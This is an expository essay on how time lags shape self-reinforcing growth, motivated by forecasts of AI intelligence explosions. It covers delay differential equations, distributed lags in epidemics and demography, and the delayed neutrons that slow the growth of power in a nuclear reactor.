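# How Time Lags Change Self-Reinforcing Growth: Acceleration, Oscillation and Stalling

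## Feedback loops, lags and the kinds of growth

A feedback loop is a chain of cause and effect in which a change in some quantity leads to a further change in the same quantity. Each trip around the loop takes time. Toby Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group concerned with the arrival of advanced AI. The microphone picks up a sound, the amplifier passes it to the loudspeaker almost at once, and the louder sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, where the next round begins. The volume therefore rises in steps that each last about a tenth of a second. Ord notes that such steps are often too brief to hear, so a model of smooth growth is good enough for most purposes. With a herd of cattle or a forest, the steps last years, and the smooth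 model becomes harder to defend.

The delay matters for AI forecasts because many of them rest on a loop of this kind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity would also outdo humans at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". The speed of such an explosion must depend partly on how long each round takes, which in AI development can be anything from seconds to decades.

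### The vocabulary of a loop

Feedback is positive, or self-reinforcing, when an increase in a quantity leads to a further increase in that quantity. It is negative, or limiting, when an increase leads to effects that push the quantity back down, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a warm room. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here. Many growing systems have both kinds of feedback. A larger cattle herd, for example, produces more calves but leaves less grass for each animal.

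A lag is the time between a cause and its effect. The cycle time is the time it takes to go once around the whole loop, including every lag. T stands for either a lag or the cycle time. Population biologists call the cycle time the generation time, and Ord uses their term.

The return per cycle, R, is the number of units that one unit produces by the end of one cycle. Suppose somebody claps once near the microphone and R is 1.5, so each trip round the loop multiplies the sound pressure by 1.5. After ten trips, or about a second, the pressure is about 58 times its original level, if the loudspeaker can produce that much. If R is 0.8, the pressure falls to about a tenth of its original level in the same time. Both are positive feedback, since the clap produces more sound, but growth requires R above 1.

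The growth rate, r, is proportional growth per unit of time, and the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r. A population growing at 0.07 per year doubles in about ten years. If a loop multiplies a quantity by R every T units of time, the average growth rate is ln R divided by T. The clap with R = 1.5 therefore doubles about every 0.17 seconds, which is longer than one trip round the loop.

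Cycle time and doubling time are easy to confuse. Cycle time is how long one cycle of the loop takes, while doubling time also depends on how much each cycle multiplies its input. Ord compares a loop that doubles its input in one second with a loop that quadruples its input in two. Both have a doubling time of one second. Starting from 1, the first loop reaches 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the first four seconds, while the second stays at 1 until it jumps to 4 at two seconds and to 16 at four. If the second loop's multiplier rises from 4 to 16 and then to 256, its doubling time falls from one second to a half and then to a quarter, but each cycle still takes two seconds. Someone who saw only the doubling times might wrongly conclude that the cycles were getting shorter.

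### Three ways to write a loop

The most familiar way is a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of a quantity x, written x′, in terms of x at the same moment:

x′ = a·x

Here a is the gain rate, which measures how strongly the quantity drives its own rate of change, per unit of time. If each gram of a bacterial colony adds 0.1 grams an hour, a is 0.1 per hour, and a colony that starts at one gram grows to e^(0.1t) grams after t hours, doubling every 6.9 hours. The equation has no lag, so each new gram starts adding more as soon as it appears, and the growth rate r equals a.

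A difference equation takes one step per cycle:

xₙ₊₁ = R·xₙ

With R at 1.5, the clap goes 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.375. The subscript n counts trips round the loop, so converting it to seconds requires T. The two forms converge as cycles become very short. At 100 percent annual interest, savings of 1 grow to 2 in a year if the bank adds the interest once, at the end. They grow to 2.25 if the bank adds 50 percent every six months and to about 2.61 with monthly additions. As the interval shrinks towards zero, the total approaches e, about 2.718, which is the value x′ = x gives after one year.

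The third form is a delay differential equation, in which the present rate of change depends on past values:

x′(t) = a·x(t − T)

In a hypothetical orchard, trees first bear seed at age five, no tree dies, and each seed-bearing tree leads to 0.2 new trees a year. The trees old enough to bear seed today are those that already stood five years ago, so x′(t) = 0.2·x(t − 5). If the orchard had 100 trees five years ago, it now gains trees at a rate of 20 a year, however many saplings growers have planted since. Trees are added continuously, as in the bacterial colony, but the rate depends on the number of trees five years earlier.

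### Solving an equation that looks back

The bacterial equation can be solved from a single starting value. In the orchard, however, next year's additions depend on how many trees stood between five and four years ago, so a forecaster must know x over a stretch of the past. Shampine and Thompson (2012), in *Delay-Differential Equations with Constant Lags*, call this stretch the history and give the need for it as the first important difference between the two kinds of equation.

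Given a history, the method of steps solves the equation one interval of length T at a time. In the first interval, t − T falls within the history, so x(t − T) is a known function and the equation becomes an ordinary differential equation. Its solution then serves as the history for the next interval.

*Analytical solution of the Sommerfeld-Page equation* (2023), a physics paper, works through the simplest case, in which a and T both equal 1 and x stays at 1 throughout the history. The history ends at time 0.

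- Between time 0 and time 1, the value one unit earlier is always 1. So x′ = 1 and x = 1 + t, which reaches 2.
- Between time 1 and time 2, the value one unit earlier is 1 + (t − 1), which is just t. So x′ = t, and integrating from the value 2 gives x = 1 + t + (t − 1)²/2, which reaches 3.5.
- Between time 2 and time 3, the same procedure adds a cubic term, (t − 2)³/6, and x reaches about 6.17.

Each interval adds one more power of t.

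Two systems that follow the same equation and start at the same value can still grow differently if their histories differ. If x in the earlier example had climbed steadily from 0 to 1 over the unit of time before time 0, it would still be 1 at time 0, but it would reach only 1.5 at time 1, compared with 2 for the flat history. For this reason, *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* (2020), a survey of methods for such equations, treats the state of a delayed system as an entire segment of its past, not just its present value.

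The start also puts a kink in the curve. In the worked example, x is flat before time 0 and has a slope of 1 immediately afterwards. The lag carries the kink forward to times 1, 2, 3 and so on, but as Shampine and Thompson explain, it gets milder each time. At time 1 the slope itself does not jump, only its rate of change. The delay equation's curve therefore begins with a trace of the microphone's staircase, which fades as the curve becomes smooth like that of a continuous model.

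According to *DelayDiffEq* (2022), which describes software for solving these equations, the method still works with several lags, and with lags that change as the system changes, as long as all of them stay above some fixed positive length. This condition becomes important for fast-growing loops. If a lag could shrink towards zero, the method's intervals would shrink with it, and even an endless series of them might never get past a certain date.

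### Growth without a lag

How growth behaves with no lag at all depends on how the rate of change responds to size. A common model is

x′ = a·xᵖ

where p is the returns exponent. With p equal to 1, doubling x doubles its rate of change, and the result is the exponential growth of the bacterial colony. With p below 1, doubling x less than doubles the rate of change. With p above 1, it more than doubles it.

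Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates this with a small economy that reinvests a tenth of its output in its inputs. It starts with 200 units of input and 20 of output, so it reinvests 2 units and its inputs grow by 1 percent. If 400 units of input later yield 40 of output, growth is still 1 percent. If they yield 80 instead, growth is 2 percent, and if 800 then yield 320, growth is 4 percent. In this second case, output quadruples whenever input doubles, so p is 2.

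The table starts each equation from x = 1 with a = 1 and shows how long the first three doublings take.

| Returns exponent p | x after time t | Length of first, second and third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

In the last row, unlike the others, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … add up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, and x passes every finite value before t = 1. Algebra gives the same result. If x′ = x², each small gain dx takes time dx/x², and these times add up to exactly 1 as x goes from 1 to infinity. For any p above 1, x also grows without limit in a finite time, which from the same start is t = 2 for p = 1.5 and t = 10 for p = 1.1.

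Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in this way is called singular growth. Super-exponential growth is the wider class, in which the proportional growth rate keeps rising without bound. In the power-law model, any p above 1 gives both, but Ord shows that this overlap is specific to the formula. If x′ = x·ln x, the growth rate is ln x, which rises without bound as x grows. But the time needed to reach a given level grows like ln(ln x), which also rises without bound, though extremely slowly, so x stays finite at every finite date. The resulting curve is doubly exponential. Starting from x = e, about 2.7, the quantity reaches roughly 15 at time 1, 1,600 at time 2 and 500 million at time 3.

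Ord doubts that anyone who uses singular models expects a literal infinity. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then fail, as exponential growth does for a herd that runs out of grass. A model can still be useful if it fits over a large range of sizes first. The standard example is the human population. In Forethought's rounded figures, it took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people meant more farmers, and also more people who might think of better ways to farm. A hyperbola like the one in the last row of the table describes these doublings quite well, but it would have been a poor guide to the decades since, in which growth has slowed. The equation x′ = a·xᵖ includes neither an upper limit nor a lag, and a fixed lag alone is enough to rule out the infinite value.

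### Fixed and distributed lags

With a fixed lag, every effect arrives exactly T after its cause. The microphone in an open field comes close to this. In a concert hall, some of the sound travels straight to the microphone while the rest bounces off the walls and arrives later, spread over a second or more. This is a distributed lag, in which the effects of one cause arrive over a range of times. The orchard would have one too if half the trees bore seed at four years and half at nine, and its equation would then be x′(t) = 0.1·x(t − 4) + 0.1·x(t − 9). The general theory in *Bifurcation Analysis of Systems with Delays* covers both kinds of lag because it lets the rate of change depend in any way on the whole segment of history.

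The hall and the orchard each have a minimum lag, a period during which none of the effect can arrive. It is a tenth of a second in the hall, the time the direct sound takes, and four years in the orchard. Some distributed lags have no such minimum. If every order in a warehouse has the same small chance of leaving at each moment, and the average wait is ten days, nearly a tenth of the orders leave within the first day and a few leave within minutes. A warehouse that ships every order after exactly ten days has the same average lag, but its minimum lag is also ten days.

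## How a lag slows steady growth without stopping it

Once the effects of its history have faded, the orchard with the five-year lag grows at a constant proportional rate, as it would without the lag, but the rate is lower. With a gain rate of 0.2 per year, the orchard would double every 3.5 years without the lag, but it doubles every 6.1 years with it.

### The growth rate with a fixed lag

To find the growth rate of x′(t) = a·x(t − T), suppose that x grows as e^(rt) and look for the r that makes the equation true. The left side is then r·e^(rt). On the right, x(t − T) is e^(rt) multiplied by e^(−rT). Dividing both sides by e^(rt) leaves

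r = a·e^(−rT)

The factor e^(−rT) is the size of the quantity one lag ago, as a fraction of its size now. The loop acts on this smaller past quantity, so the growth rate equals the gain rate multiplied by this factor. The unknown r appears on both sides of the equation because faster growth makes the past quantity smaller relative to the present one, which weakens the loop's effect.

As r rises from zero, the left side climbs from zero without limit while the right side falls from a towards zero, so for every lag the equation has exactly one positive solution, and it lies below a. A longer lag brings the solution closer to zero, but it stays positive for any finite lag.

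To solve for r, multiply both sides by T·e^(rT), which gives

rT·e^(rT) = aT

The task is now to find the number w for which w·e^w equals aT, and then divide it by T. No finite formula in powers, exponentials and logarithms gives this number, so mathematicians use a function defined for the purpose, the Lambert W function. W(z) is the number w that satisfies w·e^w = z. For example, W(e) is 1, because 1·e¹ = e, and W(1) is about 0.567. Software typically computes it by Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, according to Corless and Jeffrey, in *The Lambert W Function*. The growth rate is therefore

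r = W(aT)/T

In the orchard aT is 0.2 × 5, or 1, so r is 0.567/5, about 0.113 per year.

The equation w·e^w = z also has infinitely many complex solutions. Each corresponds to an oscillation around the trend, which may shrink or grow. *Exact eigenvalue assignment of linear scalar systems with single delay* (2018) restates the result that the real solution used here has the largest real part. Any oscillations therefore grow more slowly than the trend, if they grow at all, and shrink toward zero relative to it.

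In the previous section's worked example, where a and T both equal 1, this happens quickly. The value of x grew 1.75-fold in the second unit of time and 1.762-fold in the third, close to the formula's long-run ratio of e^0.567, or about 1.763. A different positive history would change the level of the curve but not the long-run ratio.

### When the lag matters more than the gain

The loop in this example would double every four months if it had no lag, so a is 0.173 per month. The table shows how its doubling time depends on the lag, and how doubling the gain rate or halving the lag would change that time. The table's numbers are illustrative and in months.

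| Lag | Doubling time | Doubling time with twice the gain rate | Doubling time with half the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 36 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 11.7 |

The quantity grows about 2.4-fold over each 12-month lag, because new units keep arriving from causes that were already under way. Its doubling time is therefore much shorter than the 16 months given by adding the lag to the original four months.

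Doubling the gain rate of the loop with a 12-month lag makes growth only about 1.4 times as fast. The loop acts on the quantity as it was a year earlier, and faster growth makes that earlier quantity a smaller share of the present one. The share falls from 42 percent to 29 percent, so growth speeds up by a factor of 2 × 29/42, or about 1.4.

Whether raising the gain rate or cutting the lag by the same percentage increases r more depends on the size of aT. Corless and Jeffrey's formula for the slope of W implies that a 1 percent rise in the gain rate raises r by about 1/(1 + W) percent, where W is short for W(aT). A 1 percent cut in the lag raises r by about W/(1 + W) percent. The two effects are equal when W is 1, which means aT equals e. For the loop in the table, this happens at a lag of 15.7 months. Raising the gain rate therefore increases r slightly more than an equal proportional cut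 in the lag when the lag is 12 months, and less when it is 36 months.

For very large z, W(z) is roughly ln z − ln(ln z), so at very long lags the gain rate affects growth mainly through its logarithm. At a lag of 36 months, multiplying the gain rate by ten multiplies the growth rate by about 2.1, while cutting the lag to a tenth multiplies it by about 2.8.

The reason is easier to see in a loop that multiplies by R every T units of time, which grows at the rate r = ln R/T. A stronger loop delivers more at the end of each wait without shortening the wait. If R rises from 4 to 8, the growth rate rises by half, whereas halving T doubles it. But in the equation x′(t) = a·x(t − T), shortening the lag can raise r no higher than a. Even with no lag, the loop in the table doubles no faster than every four months.

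### Adding losses

Most growing things also wear out or die. Suppose a group of workshops uses machines to build more machines. Each machine in service leads to orders for a new machines a year, an order takes T years to complete, and machines wear out at a rate of b per year. The number in service then follows

x′(t) = −b·x(t) + a·x(t − T)

Trying an exponential again gives

r + b = a·e^(−rT)

At r = 0, the left side equals b and the right side equals a. As r increases, the left side rises and the right side falls. If a is greater than b, the two sides can be equal only at a positive r, so the number of machines grows. If a is less than b, they are equal at a negative r, so the number of machines declines. The lag doesn't affect which case applies, because e^(−rT) is 1 at r = 0 for any T. At the boundary between growth and decline, the number of machines is constant, so the loop responds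 the same way to a past value as to the present one.

The lag does affect the speed. *Some Special Cases in the Stability Analysis of Multi-Dimensional Time-Delay Systems* (2014) gives the solution, which in the notation used here is r = W(aT·e^(bT))/T − b. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1 per year, the number of machines doubles every 6.9 years if delivery is immediate, every 13 years if delivery takes five years, and every 59 years if it takes fifty. A lag also slows decline. If wear rises to 0.3 per year, the number halves every 6.9 years with immediate delivery, every 15 years with a five-year lag, and every 91 years with a fifty-year lag.

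With b at 0.1, a machine lasts ten years on average. It leads to new machines at a rate of a per year, so over its life it leads to R = a/b of them, and R exceeds 1 exactly when a exceeds b. This assumes that every order is eventually completed. If half-built machines can spoil, a longer lag means more are lost before completion, and the threshold then does depend on T.

Counting the machines in service together with those on order also shows why the lag drops out, without using exponentials. New orders add a·x(t) per year to this total, and wear removes b·x(t). A delivery only moves a machine from one group to the other, so the total changes at a rate of (a − b)·x(t), whatever the delivery time. A longer lag leaves more machines on order at any moment, but it cannot change the sign of a − b.

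### Loops with many parts

The same accounting works for systems of many quantities that feed one another. Haddad and Chellaboina, in *Stability Theory for Nonnegative and Compartmental Dynamical Systems with Time Delay*, use a weighted total of this sort to prove a general theorem about equations of the form

x′(t) = A·x(t) + B·x(t − T)

Here x is a list of quantities, and A and B are matrices (tables of numbers). The entry in row i and column j of A measures the immediate effect of quantity j on quantity i, and the same entry of B measures the delayed effect. The theorem requires every entry of B, and every entry of A off the diagonal, to be zero or positive. The diagonal entries of A, which measure each quantity's immediate effect on itself, may be negative, so the system can include wear and death. Haddad and Chellaboina show that these conditions hold exactly when quantities that start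 at or above zero always stay there. Systems that meet them are called positive linear systems.

A positive linear system dies away to zero at every lag if and only if it does so with no lag. Without a lag, the equation is x′ = (A + B)·x, which is much easier to check. Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson (2013), in *Exponential Stability of Homogeneous Positive Systems of Degree One With Time-Varying Delays*, extend this theorem to lags that vary over time but stay below some fixed length. They also cite an earlier result that if a positive linear system dies away at some constant lag, it would do so without the lag too. So a constant lag cannot make a growing positive linear system die away. Bokharaie and Mason (2013), in *On Delay-independent Stability of a class of Nonlinear Positive Time-delay Systems*, count this insensitivity to lags among the most striking properties of positive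 linear systems.

Feyzmahdavian and colleagues derive a rate at which the system is guaranteed to decay, and this rate falls towards zero as the longest lag increases. For a single quantity, their equation for the rate is the machine equation, r + b = a·e^(−rT), with r negative.

A loop between two quantities shows what the general result adds. Suppose foundries supply castings for machine tools, and machine tools build more foundries. Each foundry leads to a₁ tools a year after a lag T₁, and each tool leads to a₂ foundries a year after a lag T₂. The two wear out at rates b₁ and b₂. The growth rate then satisfies

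(r + b₁)·(r + b₂) = a₁·a₂·e^(−r(T₁ + T₂))

Both stocks grow if a₁·a₂ exceeds b₁·b₂, and neither lag affects this condition. The growth rate depends on the lags only through their sum, so shortening the foundry lag by a year speeds up growth exactly as much as shortening the toolmaking lag by a year.

Loops that move in steps behave the same way. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017) studies equations in which the present value is a sum of past values, each multiplied by a matrix with no negative entries. Whether such a system dies away does not depend on how long the lags are.

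The theorem fails without the sign conditions. Leishman and Webb (2025), in *Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction*, give an example with two quantities, in which an immediate effect and a delayed effect both push each quantity back towards zero. The delayed push gives B negative entries, so this is not a positive system. Standard methods guarantee that the system settles if the lag is constant and below about 2.06 time units. It doesn't settle at a lag of 3, or when the lag climbs repeatedly from 0 to 2, even though it would settle at any fixed lag in that range.

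In *Asymptotic Stability and Decay Rates of Homogeneous Positive Systems*, Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson (2014) allow lags that grow without limit, as long as the system eventually stops responding to any given moment in its past. The system still dies away, but perhaps not exponentially. In another of Leishman and Webb's examples, where b is 1 and a is 1/2, the lag keeps growing and x shrinks as e^(−√t), which is slower than any exponential.

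### When the lag is spread out

The standard tool for distributed lags, such as the varying times an infected person takes to infect different contacts, comes from demography. Let y(t) be the number of new units arriving per unit of time, and let n(s) be the rate at which a unit of age s produces further units. Adding up the contributions from units of every age gives the renewal equation:

y(t) = ∫₀^∞ y(t − s)·n(s) ds

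If y grows as e^(rt), then y(t − s) is y(t)·e^(−rs), and dividing by y(t) leaves

1 = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs)·n(s) ds

This is the Euler–Lotka equation. Leonhard Euler derived a special form of it in 1760, and Alfred Lotka gave the continuous version in 1911. The return per cycle R is the total of n(s) over all ages, and n(s)/R, which we can call g(s), is the distribution of the lags. In these terms,

1/R = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rs)·g(s) ds

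At r = 0 the integral equals 1 however the lags are distributed, so growth requires R above 1, as it does for machines.

The orchard fits this equation too. A tree produces nothing until age five and then 0.2 trees a year forever, so its R is infinite, yet the orchard grows by only 0.113 per year. This is possible because of the factor e^(−rs), which reflects the scarcity of old trees in a growing orchard. Trees now aged 50 date from when the orchard was small, so younger trees greatly outnumber them. Half of all new trees come from parents younger than about 11.

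The equation reduces to a simple formula in two important cases. If every lag is exactly T, then R = e^(rT). If the lags follow an exponential distribution with mean T, like the waits in the warehouse where every order has the same chance of leaving at each moment, then R = 1 + rT. In *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) compare the two formulas for epidemics and show that they differ only in the distribution of lags they assume. Epidemiologists had often used the second formula, while ecology textbooks suggested the first.

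Two loops with the same R and the same mean lag can grow at very different rates. With R = 4 and a mean lag of one year, a fixed lag gives r = ln 4, about 1.39 per year, and a doubling time of six months. Exponentially distributed lags give r = 3 per year and a doubling time of 2.8 months. Over three years, the first loop grows 64-fold and the second about 8,100-fold.

### Why early arrivals count for more

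A unit that arrives early can start producing early, and so can its offspring. Suppose each unit still produces four others with an average lag of a year, but two arrive after six months and two after eighteen. One starting unit then grows to a total of 229 after three years, compared with 85 if all four had arrived after exactly a year. The extra descendants of the early arrivals outnumber those lost because the others arrive late.

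The effect is stronger when lags are exponentially distributed, because some offspring arrive almost at once. About 39 percent of a unit's offspring arrive within six months, but in a population growing at 3 per year, such early offspring make up 86 percent of arrivals at any moment. A new unit typically arrives only three months after its parent, although the lag averages a year over each parent's lifetime.

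Wallinga and Lipsitch also give a general proof, based on Jensen's inequality. Because e^(−rs) is a convex function of s, its average over a range of lags is at least as large as its value at the average lag. For a given R and mean lag, then, a fixed lag produces the slowest growth, and any spread speeds it up. To see how much, it helps to have a family of distributions that runs from one extreme to the other. Epidemiologists most often use the gamma family, as *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* notes. In the form that Plus Magazine gives, R = (1 + rκT)^(1/κ), where T is the mean lag and κT² is the variance. The formula for exponential lags is the case κ = 1, and as κ shrinks towards zero the result approaches the formula for a fixed lag. With R = 4 and a mean lag of 12 months, it gives:

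| Standard deviation of the lag (months) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 1.66 | 5.0 |
| 8.5 | 2.00 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 2.8 |
| 17 | 7.50 | 1.1 |

Even the mean and standard deviation together do not determine the growth rate. The earlier example, with arrivals at six and eighteen months, also has a standard deviation of six months, but it grows at 1.72 per year rather than 1.66.

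The mean lag T sets a lower limit on the growth rate r, (ln R)/T, but no upper limit, because a few fast arrivals can drive growth while slow ones keep the mean high. If two of the four units arrived after a week and the other two after nearly two years, the mean would still be a year, but the population would double every week. If nothing arrives before time m, however, r cannot exceed (ln R)/m. With R = 4, a mean lag of a year and a minimum of three months, the doubling time must lie between 1.5 and 6 months.

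### Measuring the spread

Wallinga and Lipsitch studied the reverse calculation, since epidemiologists can usually observe the growth rate and want to infer R. For hepatitis C, with a growth rate of 0.096 per year and a mean lag of about 20 years, an exponentially distributed lag gives R = 2.9 and a fixed lag gives R = 6.8. Someone planning to control the disease would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

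The assumed distribution of lags matters less for influenza. The 1918 epidemic grew at a median rate of 0.20 per day in 45 American cities. A Japanese household study found a mean lag of 2.85 days between cases, with a standard deviation of 0.93 days. Wallinga and Lipsitch estimate R at 1.73 using the observed distribution of lags, compared with 1.77 for a fixed lag and 1.57 for an exponential one. Their rule of thumb, derived for normally distributed lags, is that the fixed-lag formula overstates R by less than 5 percent if the standard deviation is below 46 percent of the doubling time. Influenza doubled about every 3.5 days, which puts the limit at about 1.6 days, well above the observed 0.93. Under this rule, the same spread in lags matters more in a loop that is growing faster.

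A calculation can also use the wrong lag distribution without anyone noticing. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* warns that one method of estimating R implicitly assumes exponentially distributed lags, although the lags observed in epidemics, including COVID-19, can follow quite different distributions.

Observed lags can also mislead. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, distinguish the intrinsic distribution of lags, which models typically use, from the one contact tracers see when they trace new cases back to their sources. Growth makes the two differ. In the example with R = 4 and exponential lags, tracing each new unit back to its parent would give an average lag of three months. Using that figure in R = 1 + rT, with the correct growth rate of 3 per year, would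 give an estimate for R of 1.75 instead of 4.

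## When fast and slow loops run together

A quantity can reinforce its own growth through several loops at once, some much slower than others. For example, a garden plant might spread by both runners and seeds. On average, each plant produces 0.8 new plants by runner after three months and 0.5 by seed after three years. Neither loop could sustain the population alone, because each adds less than one new plant per old plant. Together they add 1.3, so the plant spreads.

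### The growth condition

Let x(t) be the number of new plants appearing per month. Those that appear today come either from the runners of plants that appeared three months ago or from the seeds of plants that appeared three years ago. In general, if route 1 returns R₁ units after a lag T₁, route 2 returns R₂ units after a lag T₂, and so on, then

x(t) = R₁·x(t − T₁) + R₂·x(t − T₂) + …

If x grows as e^(rt), dividing both sides by e^(rt) leaves

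1 = R₁·e^(−rT₁) + R₂·e^(−rT₂) + …

This is the renewal equation with only a few possible lags. Each term on the right is the share of new units that arrive by that route. As before, growth requires a total return above 1, and the lags affect only its speed.

For the garden plant, r is 0.237 per year, a doubling time of 2.9 years. Growth is this slow, even though most offspring come from three-month runners, because a patch that spreads only by runners eventually stops growing. One seedling produces 0.8 plants by runner, which produce 0.64, then 0.51, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or five plants including the seedling. Those five plants also produce 2.5 seedlings, each of which starts a new patch. The average plant in a patch appears a year after the first one, and its seeds take another three years, so the number of patches grows about 2.5-fold every four years. That is a doubling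 time of roughly three years, close to the exact answer.

Faster runners would not help much. Even if they rooted instantly, the plant would still take 27 months to double, because each new patch would have to wait three years for a seed. Halving the seeds' lag would cut the doubling time to 21 months.

If the runners give 1.5 new plants instead of 0.8, the doubling time falls to 5.1 months, and it would be the same without seeds. The population grows about 136-fold in three years, so today's seedlings come from a generation less than a hundredth the size of the present one. They make up only 0.4 percent of new plants, compared with 25 percent in the first case.

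The next table keeps the seeds' return at 0.5 and varies the runners' return.

| Runners' return | Doubling time, runners alone (months) | Doubling time, runners and seeds (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | no growth | 126 |
| 0.8 | no growth | 35 |
| 1.0 | no growth | 17 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The fast loop can sustain growth by itself if its return, R₁, exceeds 1. A patch of runners then keeps spreading, and the growth rate r is at least (ln R₁)/T₁ regardless of the slow loop. If R₁ is below 1, r cannot exceed ln(R₂/(1 − R₁))/T₂, however short the fast lag is. Shortening the fast lag can therefore increase r without limit only if R₁ exceeds 1.

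In the table, the doubling time changes gradually as the runners' return passes 1, and at 1.1 the seeds still make a large difference. The change would be much sharper if the two lags were further apart. If runners took a day to root, the doubling time would be about 16 months at a return of 0.9 and about a week at 1.1.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

The nuclear reactor is a system of this kind that physicists have measured in great detail. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases 2.43 neutrons on average, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, while others escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. When each neutron leads on average to one in the next generation, so that R = 1, the reactor is critical and its power stays constant.

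More than 99 percent of the neutrons are prompt, emerging almost at the moment of the split. The rest are delayed because they come from fragments of the split nucleus, called precursors, that release a neutron only after a radioactive decay. For uranium-235, the delayed share β is 0.65 percent, according to *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook. It sorts the precursors into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. Tables like this depend on experiments such as those in *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium* (Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler, 1957), which measured the timing and yield of delayed neutrons from six kinds of nucleus.

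The prompt loop is much quicker. A neutron must slow down and travel through the reactor until a nucleus absorbs it. DOE puts the prompt cycle at 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds in thermal reactors, which slow their neutrons down, and at about 10⁻⁶ seconds in fast reactors, which do not. Garland's McMaster University course notes, *Reactor Physics*, give 10⁻⁴ seconds as typical. DOE calculates that the delayed loop takes 12.5 seconds on average for uranium-235, nearly all of it spent waiting for a precursor to decay. That is about 125,000 times as long as a prompt cycle of 10⁻⁴ seconds.

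In a critical reactor with these constants, the fast loop has a return of 0.9935 and the slow loop a return of 0.0065. Only about one neutron in 150 is delayed, but these neutrons raise the overall average cycle time to about 0.08 seconds, some 800 times the prompt cycle time. A Canadian training text, *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004), gives about 0.1 seconds, using a slightly larger share of delayed neutrons.

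### The reactor period

A reactor's period is the time its power takes to change by a factor of e. When the power grows at rate r, the period is 1/r and the doubling time is 0.69/r. Reactivity, ρ, measures how far the reactor is from critical. It equals (R − 1)/R, or about R − 1 when R is close to 1.

If every neutron were prompt, the period would be roughly the prompt cycle time divided by the reactivity. In an IAEA example, the reactivity is 0.012 and the cycle takes 60 microseconds, so the period is 0.005 seconds. In one second, the power would grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷. Even with a reactivity of 0.001 and a cycle of 100 microseconds, the power would grow 22,000-fold every second.

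Adding the delayed neutrons requires one change to the growth condition. A precursor has the same chance of decaying at each moment, like the orders in the warehouse, so its lag is exponentially distributed. For a group with an average wait of Tᵢ, the factor e^(−rTᵢ) becomes 1/(1 + rTᵢ). If we treat the prompt cycle time ℓ in the same way, the condition is

1 + rℓ = R·(1 − β) + R·β₁/(1 + rT₁) + … + R·β₆/(1 + rT₆)

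where β₁ to β₆ are the shares of the six groups. Garland derives an equivalent relation, known as the inhour equation. It has seven solutions for r, and when R is above 1 only one of them is positive. The other six describe effects that die away.

The table below solves the condition for DOE's six uranium-235 groups and a prompt cycle of 10⁻⁴ seconds.

| Reactivity | Period if all neutrons were prompt (seconds) | Period with delayed neutrons (seconds) |
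|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 55 |
| 0.003 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 1.3 |
| 0.0065 | 0.015 | 0.22 |
| 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.06 |

At a reactivity of 0.001, the delayed neutrons make the period about 550 times as long as it would be without them. Dividing the average cycle time of 0.08 seconds by the reactivity gives about 80 seconds, which is too long because the lags vary and early arrivals count for more in a growing population.

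The length of the prompt cycle hardly affects the period at this reactivity. Cutting it from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ seconds would shorten the period by less than 1 percent. At a reactivity of 0.008, the same cut would make the period about 90 times shorter.

### Prompt criticality

Prompt neutrons can sustain the chain reaction by themselves once R·(1 − β) reaches 1, which happens when ρ equals β. The reactor is then prompt critical. This is the same threshold as for the garden plant's runners. Engineers measure reactivity in dollars, with one dollar equal to β. The IAEA's example, which uses a delayed share of 0.7 percent, is at $1.71. At that reactivity, delayed neutrons would lengthen the period only from 0.005 to about 0.012 seconds.

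DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) points out that behaviour does not change suddenly at prompt criticality. The period shortens smoothly on both sides of it. But because the two loops differ so much in length, most of the change happens over a very narrow range of R. Raising reactivity from 0.005 to 0.008 increases R by only about 0.3 percent but makes the period 20 times shorter. By comparison, raising the return on the garden plant's runners from 0.8 to 1.5 made its doubling time only seven times shorter.

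This is why operators keep power reactors below prompt criticality. Above it, Garland explains, the power would change too quickly for a physical control system to handle. The *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* rules out even letting the reactivity approach β. But operators of TRIGA research reactors, which have specially designed fuel, deliberately go past prompt criticality to produce short pulses of power, according to the IAEA.

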